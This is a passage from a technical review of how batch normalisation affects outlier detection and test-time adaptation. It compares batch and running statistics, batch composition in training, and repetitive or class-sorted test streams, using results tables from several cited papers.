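batch standard deviation ~ N(1, (ρ + 2)/(4n))

The kurtosis ρ measures how heavy the tails are, and is 0 for a Gaussian. In that case, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is 1/√n for the mean and 1/√(2n) for the standard deviation. If rare extreme activations raise ρ to 6, the standard error of the standard deviation doubles.

An outlier also changes the statistics that normalise it. If a fraction p of all inputs are outliers, the average outlier share in a batch that contains a particular outlier is

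[1 + (n − 1)p] / n

The table uses p = 0.1. Its last column applies the earlier mixture formula, with outliers centred at 6, to this average share.

| Batch size | Standard error of mean | Standard error of standard deviation | Outlier share in an outlier's own batch | Centre of outliers after BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 32.5% | 1.36 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 15.6% | 2.11 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 11.4% | 2.47 |
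| 256 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 10.4% | 2.58 |

About two-thirds of batches of four images contain no outlier, but in the rest, outliers make up at least a quarter of the batch. Increasing the batch size beyond 64 images hardly changes an outlier's position, because the overall share of outliers is then the limiting factor.

The standard errors in the table are for clean batches. In a mixed batch, the number of outliers also varies by chance. With 10% of outliers centred at 6, the overall standard deviation is 2.06, so the standard error of the mean roughly doubles, to 0.51 for 16 images and 0.26 for 64.

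Convolutional layers have many values per image, which should reduce the noise. *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning* (2018) predicts that the variance of BN's output due to sampling falls in proportion to 1/(batch size × number of positions), and its measurements confirmed the dependence on batch size in every layer. But the prediction assumes independent values, and values at neighbouring positions are usually similar. If every pair of an image's 196 positions has a correlation of 0.1, the 196 values together carry as much information about the mean as about ten independent values. Four such images then give a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.04 if all 784 values were independent.

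*Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* (2020) tracked an early BN layer of a ResNet-50 during training on ImageNet and found that its statistics were much less stable with small batches than with batches of ordinary size.

### A detector trained to use its batch

Adaptive Centered Representations (ACR) learns to treat the majority of a batch as normal, so a higher outlier share should make its task harder. Li and colleagues varied the share from 1% to 20% on noisy CIFAR-100 images, and compared ACR with an ImageNet classifier, ResNet-152. These are the AUROCs:

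| Outlier share | ACR with deep SVDD | ACR with a binary classifier | ResNet-152, running statistics | ResNet-152, batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87.7% | 84.3% | 75.6% | 62.5% |
| 5% | 86.3% | 86.0% | 73.2% | 61.8% |
| 10% | 85.9% | 86.0% | 73.2% | 61.2% |
| 20% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 69.9% | 60.2% |

ACR with deep SVDD lost only 2.1 points, and the version with a binary classifier lost nothing. With deep SVDD, the declines were also small on organ scans (from 79.0% to 76.3% as the share of outliers rose from 1% to 10%) and on network traffic from 2011 to 2015 (from 74.0% to 71.2% as the share rose from 1% to 20%). Li and colleagues attribute the loss on network traffic to outliers making the normal majority less distinct and the batch statistics noisier.

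A range of 1% to 20% outliers covers many realistic uses. Li and colleagues note that the 57 datasets in ADBench, a collection for testing anomaly detectors, have an average outlier share of 5%, and that normal data are the majority in all of them. But ACR's training batches already contained 20% artificial outliers, so the tests at 1% to 20% never exceeded the share used in training. They also don't show how quickly ACR fails as the share approaches one half.

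Batch size had a larger effect. In one set of tests, each batch contained exactly one outlier, and in another the share was fixed at 5% or 10%:

| Batch size | Outlier share | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 66.4% |
| 6 | 17% | 77.9% |
| 11 | 9% | 82.3% |
| 16 | 6% | 84.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 83.7% |
| 20 | 10% | 84.5% |
| 40 | 5% | 85.3% |
| 40 | 10% | 86.1% |

In the first four rows, the batch grows while the outlier share shrinks, so those rows alone don't separate the effect of noise from that of the outlier's weight. Among rows with an outlier share of about 10%, AUROC rises from 82.3% with 11 images to 86.1% with 40. With 20 images, doubling the share from 5% to 10% did not measurably lower AUROC. Noise therefore seems to matter more than the outlier share in this range, although the standard deviations between runs were about two points for the smaller batches. Li and colleagues found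 little further change above 40 images.

ACR depends on BN to compare an image with the rest of its batch, and the best position for BN varies with the task. When BN was used in only one position, ACR did best on noisy CIFAR-100 images with BN near the output (68.9%, against 61.4% near the input). It was best at finding defective pixels in MVTec AD with BN near the input (80.8%, against 60.9% near the output), probably because small defects change local texture more than the overall content of the image.

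### A network not trained to use its batch

Switching ResNet-152's BN layers from running to batch statistics lowered AUROC by 13.1 points even when only 1% of the inputs were outliers. With so few outliers, their effect on the batch mean and variance can't explain most of that loss.

One possible cause is that almost all the normal images in each test came from a single class, while a classifier's training batches contain many classes. Normalising with the test batch's statistics could then remove features that identify the normal class. Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-100 itself and normalised its final features over the test batch, but this did not solve the problem. The AUROC was 70.9% with 1% outliers and 64.9% with 20%.

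With running statistics, AUROC fell from 75.6% to 69.9% as the outlier share changed, although the share should not affect the expected AUROC if each image is scored independently. Li and colleagues describe applying BN to the extracted features as well, which would explain the decline if that final step used the test batch in both versions. The comparison still isolates the choice of statistics inside the network, but the better version, which used running statistics, may not score each image independently. On organ scans, both versions scored 54.2% at an outlier share of 1%.

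### Batch statistics compared with adapting weights

The same control gives a different result for classifiers given corrupted images. In *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, which introduced UniEnt, Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024) tested batch statistics alone and with methods that also change the network's weights. They report the open-set classification rate (OSCR), the chance that the network classifies a random known image correctly and scores it as more familiar than a random outlier.

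The results below are for CIFAR-100-C with corrupted house numbers as outliers:

| Method | 17% outliers | 29% | 38% | 44% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running statistics | 40.00% | 40.03% | 39.98% | 39.92% | 39.87% |
| Batch statistics | 49.91% | 49.55% | 48.92% | 47.97% | 47.10% |
| Tent | 47.68% | 44.12% | 44.06% | 42.90% | 42.16% |
| Tent with UniEnt | 56.84% | 57.48% | 57.13% | 56.77% | 56.26% |

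More outliers reduce the benefit of batch statistics, but only by 2.8 points over this range, and even at 50% they remain 7.2 points better than running statistics. Tent loses about twice as much. Its loss is still modest compared with what happens when the batches shrink, with the outlier share held at 50%:

| Method | 200 images | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running statistics | 39.87% | 39.87% | 39.87% | 39.87% | 39.87% |
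| Batch statistics | 47.10% | 46.38% | 45.25% | 42.94% | 38.61% |
| Tent | 42.24% | 33.27% | 8.10% | 2.51% | 0.95% |
| OSTTA | 51.35% | 50.35% | 48.82% | 46.07% | 39.75% |
| Tent with UniEnt | 56.26% | 55.17% | 53.05% | 48.87% | 31.47% |

Batch statistics alone work better than running statistics with 16 images per batch, and slightly worse with eight. Tent becomes useless at batch sizes where batch statistics alone still help. Part of the reason is that Tent updates the weights once per batch, so it makes 25 times as many updates with batches of eight as with batches of 200, and each update relies on noisier data. Testing an adapting method at different batch sizes therefore measures more than the quality of the mean and variance, unless the researchers also adjust the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

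A batch with no outliers can also reduce the accuracy of methods designed for batches that contain some. When Zhao and colleagues removed the outliers from CIFAR-10-C, adding UniEnt to Tent lowered accuracy from 85.85% to 83.26%. UniEnt still splits the batch into two groups, so it lowers the network's confidence on some known images. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, however, adding UniEnt raised accuracy from 33.13% to 36.60%.

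### Accuracy can rise while detection gets worse

Li and Shelhamer compared these methods in a benchmark in June 2026. For CIFAR-10-C, they used batches of 200, half of them outliers, and restored the original weights before each new type of corruption. Their two sets of outliers were corrupted house numbers (SVHN-C) and the more similar CIFAR-100-C. Each cell gives accuracy on known images, then AUROC:

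| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.74% / 77.89% | 81.74% / 77.61% |
| Tent | 85.26% / 70.02% | 87.23% / 77.02% |
| OSTTA | 85.13% / 74.48% | 86.71% / 77.61% |
| SoTTA | 86.28% / 68.13% | 86.67% / 77.65% |
| SAR | 85.46% / 80.91% | 86.77% / 80.25% |
| UniEnt with Tent | 84.64% / 87.22% | 85.61% / 81.50% |
| Tent with sigmoid outputs | 85.08% / 83.01% | 86.05% / 81.43% |

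With house numbers, Tent gained 3.5 points of accuracy but lost 7.9 points of AUROC. SoTTA had the highest accuracy and the lowest AUROC, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would have chosen the worst outlier detector in the table. With CIFAR-100-C, Tent's AUROC barely fell.

The last row is Li and Shelhamer's own proposal, which replaces the softmax function with the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−f)). Softmax makes the class probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all be close to 0. The sigmoid turns each class's logit f into a separate probability, so all of them can be low for an unfamiliar image. Li and Shelhamer first retrained the final layer on clean data, which kept accuracy on that data at 93.9%. The change alone raised the unadapted network's AUROC on house numbers to 80.63%, and Tent then raised it further instead of lowering it.

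To see what these AUROCs mean for decisions, Li and Shelhamer chose the entropy threshold that gave the best average of two rates: the share of known images accepted and classified correctly, and the share of outliers rejected. With house numbers as the outliers, Tent accepted and correctly classified 70.2% of known images and rejected 59.8% of outliers, while UniEnt scored 65.2% and 89.5%. When they instead chose the threshold for the best accuracy on known images, the methods rejected almost no outliers. Thresholds chosen on four other types of corruption were the same, so the result doesn't depend on tuning to the test corruptions.

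They also checked the methods' own rules for keeping outliers out of the updates. OSTTA's rule rejected only 52.6% of the outliers and SAR's 9.0%, while UniEnt's rejected 77.0%. Many outliers therefore still influenced the weights.

### Outlier shares of 25% to 75% on ImageNet

The larger test is the one on ImageNet-C with alternating pure batches, described earlier. Li and Shelhamer also mixed its outliers, the corrupted version of ImageNet-O (ImageNet-O-C), evenly into every batch at shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. The weights carried over from one corruption to the next. In the alternating test, one outlier batch for each normal batch gives an overall share of 50%, and three give 75%. The table shows accuracy on known images:

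| Method | 25%, mixed | 50%, mixed | 50%, alternating | 75%, mixed | 75%, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 7.2% | 5.6% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| OSTTA | 40.1% | 38.3% | 37.8% | 35.0% | 35.1% |
| UniEnt with Tent | 36.7% | 35.5% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 32.5% |
| SoTTA | 4.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| SAR | 29.6% | 26.3% | 13.9% | 18.4% | 19.2% |
| SAR, group normalisation | 35.3% | 30.2% | 31.4% | 28.7% | 31.4% |

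The unadapted network's accuracy was 18.2% at every share of outliers. In mixed batches, all the adapting methods did worse as the share rose. Li and Shelhamer conclude that networks with BN are much more sensitive to mixed batches than to alternating ones.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the two tests cover different ranges. The mixed batches run from 25% to 75% outliers, while the alternating ones start at 50%. At equal overall shares, the two tests give results within a point of each other for Tent, OSTTA, UniEnt and SoTTA. From 50% to 75%, OSTTA loses 3.3 points in mixed batches and 2.7 in alternating ones. The number of outliers seems to affect these four methods, but whether the outliers share a batch with the known images makes little difference.

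SAR with BN is the exception, but its results are erratic. It does much worse with one outlier batch between normal ones (13.9%) than with two (21.4%) or three (19.2%). In a separate comparison, Li and Shelhamer report its best accuracy with ImageNet-O-C as 31.0%, not 26.3%, and don't explain the difference.

Without adaptation, the AUROC for detecting outliers was 43.5%, so the network was usually more confident about outliers than about known images. As the share of outliers in mixed batches rose from 25% to 75%, Tent's AUROC fell from 45.2% to 39.2% and OSTTA's from 43.8% to 41.9%, but UniEnt's rose from 47.2% to 53.6%. The paper's statement that every detection measure consistently gets worse is therefore wrong. UniEnt's improvement doesn't show that it is a useful detector, because its AUROC stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

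Most of Tent's collapse occurred even without outliers. On ImageNet-C alone, its accuracy was 9.6%, about half that of the unadapted network. Adding ImageNet-O-C as outliers lowered it to 5.6%, and adding corrupted textures, which differ more from ImageNet's photographs, lowered it to 2.5%. In contrast, Gao and colleagues found that Tent raised accuracy from 28.2% to 45.8% with batches of 64 and ImageNet-O-C as the outliers. They used a ResNet-50 whose training included heavily altered images. The original network and the update settings can therefore matter more than the share of outliers.

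The ranking of methods also changes with the type of covariate shift. On ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions, Li and Shelhamer found that SoTTA had the best AUROC by far, at 78.0%. UniEnt, which led on CIFAR-10-C with house numbers as the outliers, had 39.2%.

### Batch, group and layer normalisation

Li and Shelhamer used SAR to compare normalisers, because its designers recommend group or layer normalisation instead of BN. Each cell shows accuracy and AUROC in mixed batches:

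| Network and normaliser | 25% outliers | 50% outliers | 75% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch | 29.6% / 41.4% | 26.3% / 41.0% | 18.4% / 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, group | 35.3% / 51.3% | 30.2% / 51.7% | 28.7% / 52.9% |
| ViT-B/16, layer | 54.4% / 69.3% | 53.7% / 68.5% | 55.6% / 71.0% |

Accuracy varies by 11.2 points with BN, 6.6 with group normalisation and 1.9 with layer normalisation. The paper calls layer normalisation the most stable when it presents these results, but its conclusion calls group normalisation the most stable. The conclusion may refer to the test with alternating batches, where group normalisation scored 31.4% throughout, though the paper reports no result for layer normalisation in that test.

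The result also depends on the measure. When the share of outliers increased from 25% to 75%, the layer-normalised network's accuracy and AUROC both rose, but its OSCR fell by 5.5 points, slightly more than it did for the other two networks.

The layer-normalised network is a vision transformer, while the other two are convolutional. Its much better results could come from its design or training, and Li and Shelhamer do not show how it performs without adaptation. The two ResNet-50s are a closer comparison. The one with group normalisation does better on both measures at every share of outliers, but these two networks were also trained separately.

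### What to blame on batch statistics and what on weight updates

Li and Shelhamer did not test batch statistics with frozen weights, but Gao and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10-C, their unadapted network matches Li and Shelhamer's almost exactly, and both teams used batches of 200 with half outliers, so their results can be combined:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Running statistics | 81.73% | 77.89% |
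| Batch statistics, frozen weights | 84.20% | 80.40% |
| Tent, weights restored before each corruption | 85.26% | 70.02% |
| Tent, weights never restored | 79.38% | 65.39% |

AUROC fell only when the weights changed as well, and it fell further when the changes accumulated. Gao and colleagues also ran the network through the whole sequence of corruptions ten times. Batch statistics with frozen weights gave the same results in the tenth round as in the first, because nothing carried over between batches. Tent's accuracy fell to 32.6%.

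Two other changes to Tent support this explanation, because both improved its results while leaving the outliers in BN's mean and variance. On CIFAR-100-C, Gao and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of ten, which raised Tent's OSCR from 42.24% to 48.36%, slightly above the 47.10% for batch statistics alone. On CIFAR-10-C, they applied the entropy loss only to inputs that UniEnt's filter accepted and added a term that discourages the network from assigning every input to one class. This raised AUROC from 65.39% to 81.80%.

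The ImageNet results support the same conclusion. When batches of known images alternated with batches of outliers, the outliers did not affect the known images' batch statistics, yet four of the methods had almost the same accuracy as with mixed batches. SAR also lost accuracy with group normalisation as the share of outliers rose, although group normalisation uses no batch statistics. But the ImageNet-O-C outliers resemble the ImageNet-C images and have the same corruptions, so they may barely shift the mean and variance. The test is therefore weak evidence about more distant outliers.

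Tent's problems on CIFAR-10-C come mainly from its updates, but batch statistics can do serious damage even when the weights are frozen. This happened with the ResNet-152, and in Lin and colleagues' tests when the outliers were random noise.

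## Whether normal and outlier examples should share a batch during training

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from normal data alone. An engineer who also trains a detector on outliers must choose whether BN normalises them together with the normal images or separately.

The best-known way to use such examples is outlier exposure, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018. It adds a second term to a classifier's usual loss:

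L = E[−log p_y(x)] + λ E[−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)]

Here x is a normal image of class y, x′ is an outlier and K is the number of classes. The second term is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, so training with it lowers the network's confidence on outliers. For images, λ is 0.5. The training outliers come from a large, varied collection that does not overlap with the test outliers. Ten epochs of this training raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier's softmax score from 89.3% to 97.8%, averaged over eight sets of outliers.

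The formula does not determine how the batches are made up. One program might pass 32 normal images and 32 outliers through the network together. Another might pass the two groups through separately and add up the losses. Without BN, both programs would change the weights in the same way, but with BN they train different networks. Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify which they used. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022), Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that outlier exposure and its successors estimate BN's statistics from both kinds of data.

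### What separate batches teach

If every training batch is pure, the batch statistics can give away the answer. Take the earlier channel whose activations follow N(0, 1) for normal images and N(0.5, 1) for outliers, where a score based on one image has an AUROC of only 64%. Many networks, including ResNets, have skip connections, which carry a value past several layers and add it back afterwards. Such a network could learn to compute

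x − (x − μ)/σ

With σ close to 1, this is μ, the batch mean. In pure batches of 64, μ is about 0 for every normal image and about 0.5 for every outlier, which gives an AUROC of 99.8% during training. But the network has learned to recognise batches instead of images. In evaluation mode, the running mean is about 0.25, so every image gets 0.25 and the AUROC is 50%. Using x itself would have worked better.

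Wu and Johnson call this kind of problem information leakage. In one experiment, they trained an ImageNet classifier on batches of 32 images, with two images from each of 16 classes. The network learned to rely on this pairing. It predicted well on test batches with the same pattern, but badly on random batches or when it used running statistics.

Leakage can also happen by accident. Wu and Johnson added BN to the second stage of Mask R-CNN, an object detector that proposes regions of a photograph and then labels each one. Each graphics processor handled one photograph at a time, so all the regions in a normalisation batch came from the same photograph. Average precision (a measure of detection quality, out of 100) was 30.7 with running statistics at test time and 41.5 with batch statistics from the regions of one test photograph. Shuffling the regions between processors during training raised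 the result with running statistics to 41.7, because a region's batch then contained little information about its own photograph.

A batch of only outliers leaks more than either of these, since all its images have the same label. This may help explain why the whole-image version of DisCoPatch did worse than guessing when it used running statistics.

### One set of running averages for two groups

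Separate batches create a mismatch between training and evaluation even if the network learns no shortcut. Suppose a BN layer's inputs have mean 0 for normal images and 6 for outliers, with variance 1 in each group, and training alternates between pure batches of each. During training, BN centres both groups at 0. PyTorch's running mean settles near 3, but its running variance stays near 1 because it averages the variances within batches, which exclude the difference between the batch means. In evaluation mode, normal images are therefore centred near −3 and outliers near 3, and later layers were not trained on inputs centred at either value.

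Wu and Johnson measured a similar mismatch in RetinaNet, an object detector that applies the same final layers to five versions of an image's features at different resolutions. They could normalise the five together or separately, both in training and when computing the statistics for testing:

| Statistics in training | Statistics at test time | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 39.1 |
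| Shared | Separate | 2.1 |
| Separate | Shared | 34.1 |
| Separate | Separate | 39.1 |

Sharing statistics did no harm when the network shared them in both training and testing. Standard code produces the setup in the third row when it applies one BN layer to each group in turn, and a detector trained on pure batches with one set of running averages is in the same situation. The earlier classifier for two datasets lost its 2% of accuracy in the same way, and did best when each dataset had its own BN statistics and parameters. A program can use separate statistics and parameters when it knows which dataset or resolution it is processing, but an outlier detector would need to know whether the input is an outlier before it had made that decision.

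Some mismatch remains even when all the training data are normal. Wu and Johnson trained ResNet-50 networks with BN statistics computed from 2 to 1,024 images at a time, but always used 1,024 images for each weight update. When the statistics came from two images, using batch statistics at test time gave an error about 6.5 percentage points lower than using recomputed fixed statistics. Holding the statistics fixed for the last 20 of 100 training epochs worked about as well, with an error of 25.2%. Much of the extra error from tiny batches therefore came from changing the normalisation at test time rather than from poor weights.

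Kosson, Fan and Jaggi (2024), in *Ghost Noise for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, attribute part of this mismatch to each image influencing its own statistics in training mode but not in evaluation mode. Leaving each image out of its own statistics during training improved accuracy with moderately large groups, but it made training unstable with small ones because the normalised values no longer had a limit.

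The two modes also cause ordinary software bugs. The practitioner whose reinforcement-learning network turned every input into zeros found the same fault a few months later in an intern's project. The intern was reloading saved networks with a tool that restored them as they had been during training, so BN stayed in training mode. Finding the cause took at least six hours, and the team concluded that it had to rerun all its experiments so far.

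### What shared batches cost

In the same example, if normal images and outliers share batches in equal numbers, batch normalisation maps normal images to −0.95 and outliers to 0.95. The running statistics used after deployment give nearly the same values, so a later layer can learn to separate the two groups during training and still separate them after deployment.

Sharing a batch with outliers makes normal images harder to tell apart. The outliers raise the batch's standard deviation to 3.16, which shrinks the spread among normal images from 1 to 0.32. The number of outliers in a random batch of 16 also typically differs from eight by about two, which moves every normal image by about 0.24 after normalisation. This shift is three-quarters of the remaining spread, so it partly obscures the differences that the classifier needs.

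The outlier share can also be much higher than an engineer intends. *Outlier Exposure*, an example program in the pytorch-ood library, shuffles CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images together with 300,000 outliers and draws batches of 64. An average batch contains about 55 outliers and nine normal images, so the running statistics come mostly from outliers. Detection still worked after ten epochs, with an AUROC of 98.7% on images of textures, but the program does not report classification accuracy. Almost every test batch contains only normal images or only outliers, but this does not affect the scores because the program tests in evaluation mode.

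Measured losses in accuracy are modest. In Wang and colleagues' tests, outlier exposure lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 93.45% to 92.81%, while raising AUROC from 85.86% to 96.68%. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from the start, its classification error fell from 5.16% to 4.26%. Both experiments added a new loss along with the outliers, so they do not isolate the effect on BN, but they make it unlikely that outliers in the batch severely harm a classifier.

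### Clean and adversarial images

Much stronger evidence against sharing comes from adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Training on such images makes a network more robust. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNet-152 networks on ImageNet and tested them against an attack with 2,000 steps:

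| Training images and normalisation | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial, shared BN | 20.9% | not reported |
| Adversarial only, BN | 39.2% | 62.3% |
| Clean and adversarial, separate BN (adversarial layers used) | 38.3% | 64.4% |
| Clean and adversarial, group normalisation | 39.0% | 67.5% |

Adding clean images to batches of adversarial ones almost halved robustness. Separate BN layers restored it, although the two kinds of image still shared all the convolutional filters. The running means and variances were larger for the adversarial images. The group normalisation result is the most informative, because group normalisation also restored robustness without separate layers, by computing statistics for each image separately.

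The damage depends on how different the two groups are. Xie and Yuille found that shared BN was safe when they halved the largest permitted change to each pixel, and other researchers had reported the same for small datasets such as CIFAR-10. This fits the mixture example, where similar groups barely affect each other. The mismatch between BN's training and evaluation modes also mattered, since using running statistics in the last ten training epochs improved robustness by 3.0 points for the network trained only on adversarial images.

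A network with separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images needs a way to choose between them at test time. Xie and Yuille's network classified 79.3% of clean images correctly with the clean layers, compared with 64.4% with the adversarial layers. But *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that the type of image isn't known at test time. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) avoids the choice by using separate layers only during training, then using the adversarial layers for every image.

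Findings also differ on which part of BN has to be separate. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) found that clean and adversarial images could share batch statistics if each kind had its own learned scale γ and shift β. In RetinaNet, separate scales and shifts made little difference, but consistent statistics were essential. Adversarial training is a different task because it requires two partly conflicting kinds of behaviour from one network, and separate parameters allow the network to switch between them.

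None of this carries over directly to outliers. An adversarial picture of a dog still shows a dog, so the classifier should treat it like the clean picture, and normalising the two separately helps by removing a difference that should not matter. A detector needs the difference between normal images and outliers to tell them apart. Shared normalisation keeps that difference, whereas separate normalisation removes part of it.

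Advice on the same question is split for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a discriminator. Xie and Yuille cite a recommendation to give the discriminator batches that are all real or all generated. The practitioner with the two-dataset classifier calls this incorrect with BN and recommends an even mixture. Both can be reasonable, depending on whether the discriminator will be used after training. Most GAN users discard it and keep the generator, so its behaviour in evaluation mode doesn't matter, but that behaviour matters a great deal if the discriminator will be the detector.

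### Shared batches for detection, normal batches for classification

Wang and colleagues use both arrangements in one network. They argue that statistics from mixed data help detect outliers but are not the best for classifying normal images. Their method, PASCL, is for training sets with rare classes, which a detector easily mistakes for outliers. In their main tests on the two CIFAR datasets, the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest.

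The researchers first train the network on batches of normal images and outliers, using outlier exposure and an extra loss that pushes rare classes away from the outliers. They then copy the BN layers and the final layer, and train only the copies on normal images for a few epochs. Every test image goes through the network twice, once with the original layers to get the outlier score and once with the copies to get the class, so the system doesn't need to know in advance whether an image is normal or an outlier.

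On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with rare classes, Wang and colleagues varied which layers the second stage retrained:

| Layers retrained on normal images | Accuracy | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.32% | 94.11 MB |
| BN layers | 43.42% | 94.30 MB |
| Final layer | 44.57% | 94.20 MB |
| BN and final layers | 45.49% | 94.38 MB |
| All layers | 45.12% | 188.23 MB |

The BN copies take up almost no space and add 2.1 points on their own, or 0.9 on top of a retrained final layer. The second stage raised accuracy from 40.33% to 43.10% on the CIFAR-100 version and from 76.20% to 77.08% on the CIFAR-10 version, though the CIFAR-10 gain is within the variation between runs. AUROC stayed the same in both cases because the original layers still produced the outlier score.

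These gains do not measure the harm from mixed statistics alone, because retraining a BN layer changes γ and β as well as the running averages, and the second stage also uses a loss that corrects for rare classes. Recomputing only the means and variances on normal images would isolate the effect. The ablations also do not test the claim that mixed statistics help detection, since the network that produced the outlier scores was always trained on mixed data.

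### Outlier training in 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared shared and separate batches when training the same outlier detector. Recent work has mostly changed the outliers' labels or questioned whether to use outliers at all. *AOE* (2026) argues that training a network to give all classes equal probability on every outlier is too aggressive, and instead uses a softened version of the network's own predictions as the target. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant diseases, loads normal images and outliers through two separate streams and repeats the outliers until the streams are equally long. A program with two streams can either merge their images into one batch before the first BN layer or process them one after the other.

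*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on covariate-shifted images by over 10%. The paper attributes the drop to the loss, which trains the network to be uncertain about a wide range of images. BN running statistics that describe a mixture of normal images and outliers could also have contributed, but the experiment does not separate the two possible causes.

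### Matching training batches to deployment

For a detector that will run in evaluation mode, it is safer to shuffle normal and outlier examples into shared batches. This avoids batches of only one kind, which the network could learn to recognise, and it means the running statistics describe the same mixture the network was trained on. Because evaluation mode keeps these statistics fixed, the share of outliers after deployment doesn't affect normalisation.

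Because outlier exposure usually starts from a trained classifier, the engineer can also keep the running statistics from normal data fixed while training on outliers. An outlier at 6 then stays at 6 in training and in use, and no image affects another, so it no longer matters whether normal and outlier images share a batch. Wu and Johnson's results suggest that a trained network tolerates fixed statistics, though with larger batches fixed statistics did slightly worse than ordinary BN. Wu and Johnson did not train on outliers. Group normalisation also keeps images independent, but it requires a network designed for it.

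If the detector will use batch statistics on mixed batches, training needs a similar batch size and share of outliers. A network trained on batches that are half outliers learns to separate normal images at −0.95 from outliers at 0.95. In a deployed batch with 1% outliers, the normal images are at −0.05, almost exactly on the boundary between the groups. Li and colleagues reduce this mismatch in Adaptive Centered Representations by training on batches with a minority of outliers and scoring inputs in batches of the same kind.

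Separate batches make sense when deployment also supplies pure batches, either all normal or all outliers, and the network keeps using their statistics, as in the whole-image tests by Caetano and colleagues. The detector is then meant to use the shortcut as evidence. But the batches must be pure. In the skip-connection example, a normal image in a batch with 63 outliers would get a score of about 0.49, the same as the outliers.

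## Batches that are repetitive, selected by a rule or hostile

An engineer can match training batches to deployed ones only if they know what the deployed batches will contain. Most experiments so far have fixed the share of outliers and filled the batches at random. Real batches are often less varied than random ones. Neighbouring video frames show the same car, a clinic scans one patient several times in a row, and a review queue holds only the inputs that passed an earlier filter. BN with batch statistics subtracts whatever the inputs in a batch have in common, including features that a classifier or detector needs. A hostile user can also choose an input for its effect on the others in the batch.

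### How class information enters the mean

Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, and one channel responds to cats. Its activations follow N(5, 1) for cats and N(0, 1) for the other nine classes. Over the training data, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 3.25. Normalising with running statistics therefore gives 2.50 for the average cat and −0.28 for the average image of another class.

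If a channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 across a batch of cats, normalising with batch statistics moves the average cat to 0. The channel then no longer shows that the image is a cat. A larger batch of cats doesn't help, because it only estimates the cats' mean more accurately.

The other classes lose much less. In a batch of dogs, the average dog's value in this channel moves only from −0.28 to 0. A single dog among 99 cats gets a value of about −4.4, which ReLU turns into 0.

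Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) give a similar explanation for whole networks in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. In the last layers of a good classifier, each class forms a tight cluster, and the cluster centres lie in nearly perpendicular directions. Subtracting one cluster's centre moves that class back along the direction that identifies it, but barely moves the other classes along theirs. When they took the statistics from images of a single class, accuracy fell most on that class and rose slightly on some absent classes.

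A confidence-based outlier detector would probably raise more false alarms in such a batch, because the cat images have lost evidence for their own class. The closest measurement comes from the earlier ResNet-152 test, where nearly all the normal images came from one class and using batch statistics lowered AUROC by about 13 points. The experiments on repetitive streams below measured classification, not outlier detection.

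### How much accuracy repetition costs

Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, tested the same corrupted images in two orders. For the CIFAR datasets, they used a Dirichlet distribution, which controls how unevenly the classes are spread over time, to create long runs dominated by a few classes. For ImageNet-C, they sorted the images by class. The network was a ResNet-18, and each batch had 64 images. The table shows classification errors:

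| Method | CIFAR-10-C, runs | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-100-C, runs | CIFAR-100-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, sorted | ImageNet-C, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Batch statistics | 73.4% | 21.6% | 65.0% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 76.0% |
| Tent | 76.4% | 18.8% | 66.9% | 40.3% | 96.9% | 76.0% |
| LAME | 36.2% | 44.1% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 82.7% | 86.3% |
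| NOTE | 21.1% | 20.1% | 47.0% | 46.4% | 80.6% | 70.3% |

On CIFAR-10-C, batch statistics halved the error when the images were shuffled and raised it by about three-quarters when they came in runs. Tent was only slightly worse than batch statistics on the runs, so the statistics alone account for most of the increase in error. In the mixed batches of known images and outliers, by contrast, Tent's weight updates did more harm. Larger batches helped most methods because they contained more classes, but a system has to wait longer to fill them.

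Gong and colleagues also used naturally repetitive streams. On driving video with artificial rain, batch statistics raised the error from 12.3% to 35.4%. Two other tests used sensor recordings from people the network had not been trained on, and these are the closest of the tests to a batch from one patient. The error rose from 62.6% to 68.6% for activities recorded by body-worn sensors, and from 50.2% to 56.0% for phone data. The increase for body-worn sensors is smaller than the variation between runs.

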